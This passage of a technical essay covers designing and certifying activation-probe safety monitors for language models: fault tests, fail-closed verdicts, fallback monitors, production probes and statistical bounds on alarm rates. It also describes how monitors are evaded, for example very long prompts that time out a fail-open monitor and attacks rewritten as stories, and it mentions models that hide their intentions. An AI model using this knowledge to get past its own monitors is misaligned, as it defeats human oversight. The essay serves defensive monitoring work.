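The supervisor's questions start at the probe, so they can't reveal that the program reads the wrong layer or that the watched model's GPU delivers corrupted activations. A test of the whole chain runs the watched model on a prompt that should trigger an alarm and checks that the alarm reaches the gate. It also needs a harmless prompt, because a probe stuck at "alarm" would pass a test with only dangerous ones. Comparing scores as well as verdicts makes the test more sensitive. If a test prompt normally scores 8 and now scores 6, something has gone wrong even if both scores are above the threshold.

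*Safety Monitor for Image Misclassification* (Kwong, Chan and colleagues, 2020), a patent application from the graphics-chip maker ATI, describes a monitor that tests an image-classifying network while it is in use. The monitor enlarges the camera image and places objects with known labels in the extra space, so the network classifies the known and unknown objects together. If the network gets the known ones wrong, the monitor assigns lower confidence to the rest. When confidence falls below a set limit, the program using the network takes corrective action, such as shutting down. The monitor preferentially uses test objects that are common in real images.

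A server could do the same with the probe. If the probe scores 64 tokens at a time, the server can add recorded activations from one dangerous token as a 65th row, which increases the probe's work by about 1.6 percent. The test row then goes through the same kernel at the same time as the real rows, though a defect that affects only other rows would still go undetected.

Known-answer tests are good at detecting a monitor that has stopped or is stuck. A test every minute would reveal such a fault within about a minute, well inside the hour that the running example allows. The tests are poor at finding rare errors. If a defective chip gets one score in a million wrong, 1,440 tests a day would take almost two years on average to find a wrong score.

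The tests can add a new way for the system to fail. If each test token carries a mark that makes the gate ignore the resulting alarm, a fault that sets this mark permanently makes the gate ignore genuine alarms too. It is safer to leave the tokens unmarked and have the supervisor match alarms to tests afterwards, using the times it sent the tests.

### Writing the verdict so that corruption blocks

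A probe that follows the rule "alarm if the score exceeds the threshold" stays silent when the score is NaN. The rule should instead state when the system may go ahead:

permit only if −100 ≤ score ≤ threshold ≤ 100

Here ±100 are limits far outside the range of healthy scores. With a healthy threshold of 5, the two rules give these results:

| Score | Threshold | "Alarm if score > threshold" | Permission rule |
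|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | No alarm | Permit |
| 7 | 5 | Alarm | Block |
| NaN | 5 | No alarm | Block |
| −10³⁷ | 5 | No alarm | Block |
| 7 | NaN | No alarm | Block |
| 7 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | No alarm | Block |
| 0, because nothing was added up | 5 | No alarm | Permit |

No limit on the score can catch the failure in the last row, where the sum never ran. Detecting it requires a signature or a known-answer test. Compilers can also undo the rule. Some speed settings let the compiler assume that NaN never occurs, and it may then turn "not at or below the threshold" back into "above the threshold". A tester should feed NaN to the compiled program and confirm that it blocks.

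The monitor's verdict, like its on/off setting, needs more than one bit. If one 32-bit pattern means "permit" and every other pattern means "block", a random pattern has about a one in four billion chance of meaning "permit". All zeros and all ones must mean "block", since broken hardware produces those patterns most easily.

A long code doesn't protect against an old permission left in memory, because the old permission's code is still valid. Each permission should therefore specify which action it is for and when it expires. Suppose the watched model tries to send an email using a 300-token request. The gate holds the email until it has 300 valid permissions for that request, one per token, with none older than 50 milliseconds when the last one arrives. If the model takes longer than 50 milliseconds to write the request, the probe has to score the stored activations again at the end.

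When the probe crashes, new permissions stop arriving, the old ones expire, and the gate blocks the next action before any watchdog or supervisor has detected the crash. Avionics programmers have a similar habit, included in Daniels's list, of writing outputs to the hardware again in every cycle so that a corrupted output doesn't last.

### Responses in order of severity

The engine guidelines call for staged reactions. A fault starts as an "assumed defect" and becomes a "confirmed defect" only after it has lasted for a set time or recurred a set number of times, and the designer defines a reaction for each stage. The guidelines permit stopping the engine only when no other controllable reaction is available. Fraunhofer IISB's battery software applies the same idea with adjustable settings. Its *System Introduction* describes three values that engineers set for each kind of fault: its severity,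 the number of events that confirm it, and the delay before the system enters its error state, which is zero for fatal errors.

For the probe, the stages could look like this:

| Response | What it deals with | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the verdict | Transient faults | A defective chip that happens to be right the second time |
| Move the probe to another machine | Defective chips and memory | Wrong activations from the watched model's GPU |
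| Hand over to a simpler monitor | A probe that fails on every machine, for example after a bad update | Subtle dangers that simple rules can't recognise |
| Block the model's actions | The lack of any working monitor | The model still runs, and its work piles up |
| Stop the system | A gate that no longer blocks | Unfinished work, and a slow restart |

While the first two responses run, the gate blocks the action because it does not yet have permission. If a standby machine already has the 8 kilobytes of weights loaded, moving the probe there takes little longer than a rerun. The supervisor should test the standby probe on a few questions before relying on it.

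A simpler monitor might let the model read files and answer questions but refuse every command that changes something. Biondi, Nesti and colleagues propose a similar handover for robots and vehicles in *A Safe, Secure, and Predictable Software Architecture for Deep Learning*. Their design adds a timer to the Simplex architecture. Neural networks normally control the machine, and a watchdog checks that their outputs arrive on time. If an output is late, missing or apparently dangerous, control passes to a simpler controller in a separate, protected part of the system.

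Returning to normal needs as much care as the handover. If the system switches back after the first good answer, an intermittent fault can make it alternate between the two controllers. Biondi and colleagues therefore recommend hysteresis, meaning a stricter condition for switching back than for switching away. For the probe, the condition could be 1,000 correct test answers in a row. The engine guidelines likewise say that designers should decide case by case how a reaction ends, and should avoid abrupt transitions.

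### What a false hardware alarm costs

Fault detectors also raise false alarms, and how much these matter depends on what happens after each one. The probe gives 1,000 verdicts a second, or 86.4 million a day. If the hardware checks wrongly report a fault in one verdict per million, they will raise about 86 false alarms a day.

If the response is a rerun, the 86 reruns a day take fewer than a million operations in total, which any processor completes in a fraction of a second. Even if each one delayed a user by 50 milliseconds, the delays would add up to 4.3 seconds a day. If the response is a shutdown and a five-minute restart, the system runs for an average of 1,000 seconds and then stops for 300, so it is out of service 23 percent of the time.

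Rerunning first also makes the severe responses practical. If false reports are independent, two in a row on the same verdict occur once in 10¹² verdicts, or about once in 32 years, and an operator could tolerate a shutdown that rare. But a false report caused by rounding on an unusual input could well recur when the probe reads the same input again, so the designer has to measure how often reruns fail on healthy machines.

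The operator should also count the reruns that succeed, since a defective chip may have caused some of the false reports that prompted them. At the assumed rate, a healthy machine averages 3.6 false reports an hour and would reach 15 in an hour by chance only about once in 19 years. A machine that reaches 15 in an hour therefore probably has a defect, and the operator should take it out of service even if every rerun gave a clean result.

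### Failing closed or failing open

Sooner or later no working monitor will be available, and the system must then either block the action (fail closed) or let it through (fail open). AI providers face this choice with content filters, the classifiers that screen prompts and replies for harmful text. Microsoft's *Content filtering* documentation for OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud (October 2024 version) states that if the filter is down or can't finish in time, the request completes without filtering.

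The reply then contains an error message saying that the contents were not filtered. But the request still returns the usual success code, and the field that gives the reason for stopping holds a normal value, as it would if the reply had passed the filter. An application that checks only those two would pass on the unfiltered text. A customer who wants to fail closed has to write code that looks for the error message and discards the reply.

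Failing open is reasonable when most requests are harmless, a missed harmful one does limited damage, and many people depend on the service. Failing closed makes more sense when an action is irreversible. As a rough example, if a monitor averages one genuine alarm per week and is down for an hour, the chance of a dangerous action in that hour is about one in 168. Failing closed is then worth it if a missed alarm costs more than 168 times as much as an hour's interruption, or about $1.7 million for a $10,000 interruption.

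That calculation assumes that outages and dangerous requests are unrelated. If the system fails open, an attacker who discovers that very long prompts make the monitor time out can disable the monitor this way, and will then send the dangerous request. The chance of a dangerous action during the outage rises to nearly one, and the break-even point falls to about $10,000. If the system fails closed, the attacker can interrupt the service but can't get the request through.

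The time limit affects both policies. If the limit is 50 milliseconds and one verdict in 10,000 takes longer, a probe giving 1,000 verdicts a second will exceed it every ten seconds on average, or 8,640 times a day. Each time, a system that fails closed blocks text needlessly, and one that fails open leaves text unchecked. Biondi and colleagues point out that most software for running neural networks is designed for good average speed and can have long, unpredictable delays, especially when several networks share the hardware. A limit based on measurements from a quiet server will therefore be too short on a busy one.

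An operator can have the gate fail open for text that a person will read before acting on it, and fail closed for payments, deletions and commands. The server can keep the activations for whatever the gate lets through and score them once the monitor works again.

### When stopping is dangerous

Failing closed assumes that doing nothing is safe, which is nearly true for a car engine. *E-gas Monitoring Concept* reports that the working group rated unintended acceleration at level B of ISO 26262 but gave no safety level to missing acceleration or unintended deceleration. The monitor can therefore cut the engine's power, although stopping the engine completely is the last resort.

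An aircraft's flight controls can't simply stop, so they have to be fail-operational, meaning that they keep working correctly after a fault. *EGAS Architecture Concept* notes that automated driving increases the demand for fail-operational systems, and recommends studying designs from aviation. Fail-operational systems need at least one more processing unit that can take over, which makes them larger and more expensive. In *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications*, Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues conclude that it would be extremely difficult to design monitors that make a neural network fail safely in an aircraft, and that only the most valuable uses would justify the effort.

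Biondi and colleagues suggest simulating the consequences of a control action before the machine carries it out. If the simulation predicts danger, the simpler controller can take over early enough to keep the machine running. A later handover may leave only enough time to stop it safely. They treat the simulation as optional because it requires an accurate model of the machine and a second copy of the neural controller.

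A language model that runs commands can be in the same position. If the gate closes while it is moving a hospital's patient records to a new database, some records may exist in neither database. The designer should divide such a job into steps that the system can complete or undo, and permit each step as a whole. The simpler monitor then needs a short list of commands for completing or undoing the current step, which it can allow without the probe.

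## What can be proved about activation monitors on correct hardware

Checksums, repeated runs and watchdogs help a monitor run as its developer released it, but they can't fix flaws in the monitor itself. Even on flawless hardware, a probe will miss a dangerous request if its weights don't respond to that kind of danger. This section covers how much a developer can prove about a monitor's verdicts when the hardware makes no errors.

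### Four claims that sound alike

A developer who calls a monitor "verified" or "guaranteed" may be making any of four claims:

1. The code computes the specified function.
2. The verdict stays the same when the input changes slightly.
3. The false-alarm rate is below a stated limit.
4. The missed-alarm rate is below a stated limit.

A guarantee about a probe is useful only if it limits both false alarms and missed alarms at the same threshold. For example, a probe whose weights and constant are all zero always scores 0, so with a threshold of 5 it never raises an alarm. The developer can prove that the code computes exactly this function, that no change to the input alters the verdict, and that the false-alarm rate is zero, but the probe misses every danger. A probe that always raises an alarm misses no dangers, but nobody could use it.

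A developer can realistically prove that the code for the probe in the running example is correct. The specification is one line long, and verification tools can prove that the loop reads exactly 4,096 weights and that an invalid score blocks the action. The proof has to allow for rounding. If the absolute values of the products add up to 100 and the chip adds them in 32-bit format, the rounding error can't exceed about 0.024 and is usually far smaller. The developer can then claim that the verdict is mathematically right for every token whose score is at least 0.024 away from the threshold.

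The effect of small changes in the activations is also easy to calculate. If no activation changes by more than Δ, the score changes by at most

Δ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₄₀₉₆|)

With weights of average size 0.02, the sum in brackets is about 82, so changes of up to 0.01 in every activation move the score by at most 0.82. A token that scores 6 against a threshold of 5 still triggers the alarm after such changes.

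But users change words, and changing one word can move thousands of activations by much more than 0.01. To prove something about changes in wording, the developer would have to trace their effects through every layer of the language model. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons this is hard. The approximations that verification tools use get looser with each layer, until the result is uninformative. Text also has no natural equivalent of slightly brightening a pixel in an image, since changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

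### Patterns of active neurons

Engineers working on self-driving cars faced a related problem, because a network that recognises traffic signs gives an answer for any image, even one unlike anything in its training. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) proposed a monitor that raises an alarm when the network is given such an image.

After training, the developer runs the training images through the network again and observes the activation of each neuron in one layer near the output. A neuron counts as on (1) if its activation is above zero and off (0) otherwise. For each class of image, the monitor stores the on/off patterns of all the training images that the network classified correctly.

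When the deployed network classifies a new image, the monitor compares the image's activation pattern with the patterns stored for the predicted class. It raises an alarm if no stored pattern is within an allowed Hamming distance, which is the number of positions in which two patterns differ.

Suppose the layer has four neurons and the network correctly classified three training images of a stop sign.

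| Training image | Activations | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8, 0, 1.2, 0 | 1010 |
| B | 1.1, 0, 0.4, 0 | 1010 |
| C | 0.5, 0, 0.9, 0.3 | 1011 |

The network now classifies a new image as a stop sign, with activations 0, 0.7, 1.0 and 0.2. Its pattern, 0111, differs from 1010 in three positions and from 1011 in two. The verdict depends on the distance the developer allows:

| Allowed distance | Patterns accepted, out of 16 | Verdict on 0111 |
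|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | Alarm |
| 1 | 8 | Alarm |
| 2 | 14 | No alarm |
| 3 | 16 | No alarm |

At a distance of 3, the monitor accepts every possible pattern, so it is as useless as the probe with zero weights. The developer chooses the distance by testing the monitor on labelled images that weren't in the training set.

Cheng and colleagues did this for a network that classifies handwritten digits, monitoring a 40-neuron layer. The network misclassified 1.19 percent of the test images. The last column below is calculated from that figure and the other two columns.

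| Allowed distance | Images that raised an alarm | Alarms on misclassified images | Share of all misclassified images caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.7% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.9% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 31.7% | 16% |

Allowing a larger distance removed most of the false alarms, but the monitor then missed five out of six mistakes.

The paper claims a "sure guarantee" that whenever this monitor reports an unfamiliar pattern, the pattern really is unfamiliar. It argues that this makes certification easier, because road traffic will differ from any test set and a probability measured on the test set may not hold on the road. The guarantee is real, but it covers only the stored record, meaning that the monitor's lookup is correct and that none of the recorded training images can raise an alarm. The developer still has to measure how often an unfamiliar pattern means a wrong answer,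 and how often a wrong answer has a familiar pattern.

The monitor also scales poorly because it stores its patterns in a binary decision diagram, a compact tree of yes-or-no questions that in practice handles only about 200 neurons. For a larger layer, the developer can limit the monitor to the neurons that most influence the answer. The probe reads 4,096 activations, so a pattern monitor for it would ignore about 95 percent of them.

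### Boxes around normal activations

An on/off pattern also ignores size, so activations of 0.01 and 50 look the same. The monitor in *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) instead stores the smallest and largest value of each neuron in the training data for each class. With two neurons, these limits form a rectangle around the data, and with more neurons, a box in more dimensions. The monitor raises an alarm if a new input falls outside the box for the predicted class. The activation limits that catch flipped bits are built the same way, but here an unusual value suggests an unusual input.

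A box monitor for the running example would store two limits for each activation, which would take 16 kilobytes in all, so it avoids the pattern monitor's size problem. It would make 8,192 comparisons per token.

A single box can contain a lot of empty space. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) gives an example with five training points for two neurons: (0.2, 0.8), (0.1, 1.0), (0.1, 0.5), (1.0, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.2). The box around them runs from 0.1 to 1.0 for the first neuron and from 0.2 to 1.0 for the second. A new input at (0.9, 0.9) is inside the box, although no training point is near it.

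Henzinger and colleagues therefore group similar points first and draw a box around each group. Here, the first three points form one group and the last two another. The new input at (0.9, 0.9) is outside both boxes, so the monitor raises an alarm. To measure how much empty space this removes, Wu and colleagues divide the large box into a grid of 5 × 5 cells and count how many the small boxes touch. Here they touch seven of the 25 cells, or 28 percent.

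Another refinement in the same paper is to also draw boxes around the network's mistakes. The monitor accepts an input that falls only in a box of correct decisions, marks it uncertain if it falls in boxes of both kinds, and rejects anything else. If many inputs are uncertain, the developer can try smaller boxes. If that doesn't help, the network doesn't separate correct decisions from mistakes well at that layer. For a language model, an operator could send the uncertain cases to a slower and more capable monitor.

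Two results have been proved about box monitors. An input used to build the boxes never raises an alarm, and every alarm is genuine once the boxes have "converged", meaning that no further input from the known classes would enlarge them. However, a developer can't confirm convergence without seeing every input that will ever arrive.

Neither statement limits missed alarms. Henzinger and colleagues explain that a point inside the box may still belong to something entirely new, although any point outside it certainly differs from the training data.

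### A monitor that provably ignores small changes

Activation monitors raised too many false alarms when a Denso engineer tried them on a model race track, because slight changes in daylight were enough to switch a neuron on or off. Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, solves this by calculating in advance how small changes could affect the neurons.

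Suppose a neuron computes 2a − b from two inputs, and a training image has a = 0.5 and b = 0.98. Its value is 0.02, so it counts as on. If each input can change by up to 0.01, the value can fall to 2 × 0.49 − 0.99 = −0.01 or rise to 2 × 0.51 − 0.97 = 0.05. The neuron could be on or off, so the monitor records a "don't care" in that position. If the three neurons before it are certain to be on, off and on, the monitor stores both 1010 and 1011.

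In a real network, the calculation computes lower and upper bounds on every neuron's value, layer by layer. For a box monitor, it then widens the box to include these bounds. The developer can also start the calculation at a later layer, in which case "a small change" means a small change in that layer's activations.

The monitor provably raises no alarm if every input value (or every activation at the chosen starting layer) is within Δ of the corresponding value for some training example. In the race-track test, the false-alarm rate fell by 80 percent, from 0.62 to 0.125 percent. The monitor still detected unfamiliar situations such as darkness, a construction site and ice on the track at roughly the same rate as before.

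The theorem rules out false alarms only on inputs close to the training data, and it doesn't establish how much of the traffic will be that close. The 0.125 percent figure and the detection rate are measurements from one laboratory. Cheng also reports that some monitors raised no false alarms but hardly any genuine ones.

If a dangerous input lies within Δ of a harmless training example, the theorem guarantees that the monitor will miss it. That may be acceptable for camera images, where a tiny change in brightness rarely creates a hazard. It is riskier for text, because a harmless question about computer security and a request for help with an attack can be very similar.

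### Probes in production

Companies that monitor language models have instead mostly trained probes on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text, then measured how often the probes are wrong. In January 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic both described probes built for their commercial models.

The Google DeepMind team compared simple linear probes, more complex ones and a prompted language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on requests for help with cyberattacks. The linear probe in the first column below averages its scores over all tokens. The one in the second column takes the highest value of a running average, so it is closer to the running example. The selected probe uses learned weights to compute averages over ten-token windows, then takes the highest average.

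| Test set | Linear, average | Linear, highest running average | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms: short harmless prompts | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms: very long harmless prompts | 0.5% | 13.6% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| False alarms: long conversations about security | 8.2% | 75.4% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Missed: short attacks | 13.7% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
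| Missed: attacks inside very long prompts | 99.1% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed: attacks spread over a conversation | 63.3% | 5.4% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed: attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 14.2% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The first linear probe missed nearly all short attacks hidden in hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens, because averaging over the whole text diluted their signal. Taking the highest value instead fixes this, but a long text then has many more chances to raise a false alarm.

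The selected probe had a somewhat higher overall error than Gemini 2.5 Flash but cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Kramár and colleagues got the best results by combining the two, using the probe to classify the clear cases and the language model to classify the doubtful ones. One combination made fewer errors than the language model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide.

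*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe for Anthropic's system, which is designed to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe reads the activations of every layer and smooths its scores over neighbouring tokens. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations, such a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate four-billion-parameter language model needs about eight billion, or 21,000 times as many.

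The probe scores every conversation with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When its score passes a threshold, a second classifier, built from a small language model, also scores the conversation, and the system combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05 percent of requests for refusal. The system used about one-fortieth of the computation of an earlier version that used a language model for everything.

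To measure missed alarms, Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack the system. In about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, the attackers found one serious weakness. A weakness counted as serious if an attack got useful answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. No attack worked on all eight. In 569,000 attempts on an earlier two-stage system without probes, attackers found five serious weaknesses.

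The rate fell from 0.009 to 0.005 per thousand attempts, but the new rate is based on only one event. Its 95 percent upper bound is 0.024 per thousand, well above the old system's measured rate, and that bound assumes the attempts were independent, which they weren't because attackers learn from their failures. The test is good evidence that the new system is hard to break, but it doesn't show that the new system improves on the old one.

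Neither company's report proves a limit on the rates of false or missed alarms. The rates were measured on particular test sets, and the Google DeepMind table shows how much they vary between sets.

### Putting a bound on false alarms

Statistics can turn a measurement like this into a bound. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) applies a standard method to activation monitors. The operator collects harmless conversations that are independent of each other and typical of future traffic, records the probe's highest score in each, and sets the threshold to the highest of these scores.

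Suppose the operator wants at most 5 percent of harmless conversations to raise an alarm. Some score, call it s, is exceeded by exactly 5 percent of them. The threshold is too low only if it is below s, which happens only if every conversation in the sample scored below s. For m conversations, the chance of that is 0.95ᵐ. To be 95 percent confident in the threshold, the operator needs

0.95ᵐ ≤ 0.05, so m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

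The operator therefore needs at least 59 independent harmless conversations. With fewer, no finite threshold meets the requirement, and the operator can satisfy it only by never raising an alarm. This happened in one of Gao's tests, on an AI agent that operates business software, where only 23 independent harmless samples were available. Like the probe with zero weights, the monitor had a false-alarm rate of zero because it never raised an alarm.

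A larger sample lets the operator choose a lower threshold, which catches more dangerous cases. The operator can set the threshold at the second-highest score with 100 samples, or at the twelfth-highest with 372, and still meet the 5 percent limit.

The samples have to be whole conversations because tokens from one conversation aren't independent, and because the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of checks. If each check has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one is 40 percent after ten checks and 64 percent after 20. The probe in the running example checks every token. Its false-alarm rate per token would have to be below one in a million for us to be sure that fewer than 0.05 percent of 500-token replies raise a false alarm.

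A limit of 5 percent is also much too high for a busy server. At 1,000 tokens per second, the model writes about 173,000 replies of that length a day, so 5 percent would be 8,640 false alarms. Proving a limit of 0.05 percent, the share that Anthropic's system flagged, takes at least 5,990 independent harmless samples, which is feasible because harmless text is plentiful.

Conformal calibration, a related method, needs fewer samples but gives a weaker guarantee. It counts how many of n harmless samples score at least as high as the new input, adds one, and divides by n + 1. The monitor raises an alarm if the result is at or below the chosen limit on the false alarm rate. With 19 samples, an input that scores higher than all of them gets 1/20, just low enough for a 5 percent limit. The guarantee covers only the average false alarm rate over all the sets of samples the operator might have drawn,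 so the actual rate with a particular set of 19 could be well above 5 percent. Having 95 percent confidence in the particular threshold in use requires the larger sample of 59.

*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) tested this on language models that rate how suspicious an email looks. For Claude Sonnet 4, a threshold chosen in the usual way for 1 percent false alarms produced 4 percent. Conformal calibration on 2,000 legitimate emails reduced this to 0.8 percent, but the share of phishing and spam caught fell from 93.8 to 87.5 percent. For GPT-4o, the share caught fell from 88.7 to 56.4 percent. The models used only 10 or 11 different scores, so few distinct thresholds were possible.

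Both methods limit only false alarms. They set the threshold using samples that contain nothing dangerous, so it could be higher than the score of every dangerous conversation. In a test on AI agents that had read planted instructions, one of Gao's monitors gave a dangerous attempt a higher score than a harmless one 92 percent of the time. But at its threshold for 5 percent false alarms, it detected none of the 38 dangerous cases, because the highest harmless scores were above all the dangerous ones.

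### The same bound for missed alarms

The operator can also use this argument to choose a threshold. The operator collects independent dangerous conversations, records the probe's highest score in each, and sets the threshold just below the lowest of these scores. With 59 conversations, the operator can be 95 percent confident that the probe misses at most 5 percent of such conversations.

One threshold has to satisfy both conditions to limit both kinds of error. If the highest of 59 harmless scores is 4.1 and the lowest of 59 dangerous scores is 5.3, any threshold from 4.1 up to just below 5.3 works. Each bound holds with 95 percent confidence, so both hold together with at least 90 percent confidence. If one dangerous conversation scores 2.6, no threshold meets both conditions with these samples. The operator then needs larger samples, weaker limits or a better probe.

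If the threshold is already fixed, the operator can test it on new dangerous conversations and apply the zero-failure formula used for fault injection, which requires the same number of samples here.

The algebra is symmetrical, but the supply of samples isn't. The running example assumes about one genuine alarm per week, so collecting dangerous cases from real traffic takes a long time:

| Limit on missed alarms | Independent dangerous samples needed | Time at one per week |
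|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 7 months |
| 5% | 59 | 14 months |
| 1% | 299 | 6 years |
| 0.05% | 5,990 | 115 years |

These times are still too optimistic. An operator finds most dangerous conversations because the probe raised an alarm, so the collection leaves out those the probe missed. Tested on the attacks it had already caught, a probe that catches half of all attacks would appear to catch every one. To avoid this, people would have to find dangerous conversations without the probe's help, for example by reading randomly chosen ones. If one conversation in a million is dangerous, they would have to read about 59 million to find 59.

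Developers therefore write dangerous examples themselves, pay people to attack the model, or have another language model generate examples. This produces many samples, but 1,000 variations on ten ideas are closer to ten independent samples than to 1,000. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, had a language model write additional spam emails based on one to ten real ones. Doubling the number of examples this way improved the probes about as much as doubling the number of real emails. With ten or twenty times as many examples, the probes did worse again, and some of the generated emails were very similar to each other.

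Tyagi and Heimersheim focus mainly on models that might hide their intentions, for which developers may have only one to three confirmed examples. They found that adding many harmless examples to the training set partly makes up for this shortage. These extra examples don't improve the bound, which depends on the number of dangerous test cases.

The samples must also resemble future dangerous cases, which is the hardest condition to meet. Google DeepMind's selected probe missed 8.6 percent of short attacks but 42.5 percent of attacks rewritten as stories. A 10 percent bound on the miss rate, based on plainly worded attacks, could be valid for those attacks even if the miss rate for rewritten ones were about four times the bound.

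### What formal proof has to offer

A proof covers every input that meets its conditions, however rare, so an attacker can't get around it by choosing unusual ones. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a paper on controllers for mobile-phone networks, explains that statistical bounds based on random errors don't give this protection because an attacker's errors aren't random.

The difficulty is deciding what to prove. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) write in *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, that "verification presupposes a specification". For two aircraft, the specification can be two inequalities on position and velocity, but nobody has written down which combinations of 4,096 activations amount to dangerous intent.

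Kezins and colleagues tried to get around this by using examples to define what counts as dangerous. They ran 10,000 toxic texts through a classifier, drew a box around the resulting activations, and checked whether the classifier would flag every point in the box. For a linear probe, this check is exact and fast. For each activation, we take whichever end of its range in the box gives the smaller product with its weight, then add these products and the constant. If this sum, the lowest possible score in the box, is above the threshold, the probe flags every point in the box.

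The tests covered three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, with single large boxes and with several smaller ones. Every configuration contained at least one point that the classifier would let through, even when the threshold was low enough to catch every toxic text in the test set.

The large number of activations makes this result almost inevitable. Suppose each of the probe's 4,096 products can vary by up to 0.05 either way, independently of the others. A typical text then moves the score by about 2 because most of the variations cancel out. At the worst corner of the box, where every product is at its lowest, the score drops by 205. Probably no text would produce that corner. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that they can't convert such a point back into text, so they haven't shown that any particular toxic message would get through.

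Even a successful proof about the Llama classifier's single box would have covered only 23 percent of the toxic texts that the researchers had set aside for checking, because the rest fell outside the box.

The paper also replaces the boxes with bell-shaped probability distributions fitted to the toxic examples. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, this method certified 90 percent coverage for GPT-2, 80 percent for Llama and 55 percent for BERT. These results are exact for the fitted distributions, but whether future toxic texts follow those distributions is again a statistical question.

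### What statistical bounds have to offer

Statistical bounds apply directly to the rates an operator cares about, and they work for any monitor, however complex. They need labelled examples but no mathematical definition of danger. This is a big advantage for language models, and I expect most practical guarantees about activation monitors to take this form. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) likewise considers probabilistic guarantees more feasible than worst-case ones for complex systems, but warns that they can miss rare events, which are what a safety monitor is meant to catch.

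The weakness of these guarantees is that they assume future inputs resemble the samples. If the distribution of harmless inputs changes by a total-variation distance of ε, meaning that no event's probability changes by more than ε, the conformal limit on false alarms rises from α to α + ε. For example, if α is 1 percent and ε is 5 percent, the limit rises to 6 percent. An operator rarely knows ε, and an attacker can make the corresponding change in dangerous inputs very large.

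The assumption can also fail without an attacker. In Gao's test with planted instructions, thresholds certified for a false-alarm rate of at most 10 percent produced rates of 18.7 to 20 percent. If the test cases had come from the same distribution as the calibration samples, the chance of a rate of 18.7 percent or more would have been only about 0.2 percent. False alarms were also unevenly spread across tasks. One monitor had a false-alarm rate of 2.7 percent overall but 14.3 percent on tasks in the messaging program Slack.

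The table shows what each method supports. None of the entries limits missed alarms for attacks that differ from the examples.

| Method | Claim it supports | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Program verification | The code computes the specified function | The specification includes rounding and invalid values |
| Sum of the weights' sizes | The verdict survives small changes | The changes are small in the activations, not just in the text |
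| Pattern or box monitor | No false alarm on a recorded training input | The input is exactly the same |
| Provably robust monitor | No alarm close to a training input | Every value is within Δ |
| Threshold from harmless samples | Limited false-alarm rate | Independent samples, same kind of traffic |
| Threshold from dangerous samples | Limited missed-alarm rate | Independent samples, same kinds of danger |
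| Box of dangerous activations | No missed alarm inside the box | Future dangers fall inside it |

A new version of the monitored model invalidates most of these results. Its activations differ, so the developer has to retrain the probe, redraw any boxes and set a new threshold. Bista and colleagues recommend a fixed order: train, validate, freeze the scoring program, calibrate it on fresh samples, and then deploy it.

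Dangerous samples are too scarce to replace each time the model changes. The operator should therefore store the text of each conversation as well as its activations, then run the text through the new model to get new activations. This works only for conversations that weren't used to train the probe. Adding a missed attack to the training set may improve the probe, but it leaves the operator with one fewer sample for proving the improvement.

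## What can be proved when the hardware may be faulty

The proofs in the previous section assumed a chip that makes no errors. If we drop that assumption completely and allow a fault to change any bit on the machine at any time, no program can guarantee its own output. Even if the program computes the right verdict and stores "alarm" in memory, a fault can change it to "no alarm" just before the gate reads it. Adding another check doesn't help, because a fault can occur after the check or change its result.

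Every guarantee must therefore specify which faults may occur and which part is assumed to work. A majority vote among three copies protects against one faulty copy if the voter works. The 32-bit code for "permit" protects against random patterns if the gate compares it correctly, but a fault that wrote exactly that code would pass the gate.

### A guarantee for the probe

Suppose at most k of the 4,096 activations are wrong when the probe reads them, and everything else works. Without limits, one wrong activation could move the score by any amount. The program can prevent this by clipping: it replaces any activation above a fixed upper limit uᵢ with uᵢ, and any below a lower limit lᵢ with lᵢ. After clipping, the correct value and the corrupted one both lie between the limits, so they differ by at most the width of the range:

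change in score ≤ |wᵢ| × (uᵢ − lᵢ)

The changes from several wrong activations add up, so k faults can move the score by at most the sum of the k largest products of weight magnitude and range width. With weights up to 0.02 and ranges 16 wide, one fault moves the score by at most 0.32 and three by at most 0.96. If a token scores 5.5 against a threshold of 5, no single wrong activation can suppress the alarm, but the bound for two is 0.64, which doesn't rule out suppression.

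The program can apply the same bound while it runs, using only the score it has computed. If that score is 4 and at most three activations are wrong, the correct score is at most 4.96, so the probe would also have given "no alarm" without hardware errors, though that verdict can still be wrong about the text.

Clipping code that replaces a value if it is too high or too low leaves NaN unchanged, so the code should keep a value only if it lies within the limits and replace everything else. The developer also has to set the limits before measuring the probe's accuracy, because narrow limits cut off real information. If one of the model's naturally large activations needs a range 1,000 wide, the probe's weight on it must stay below 0.00032 to keep the 0.32 bound.

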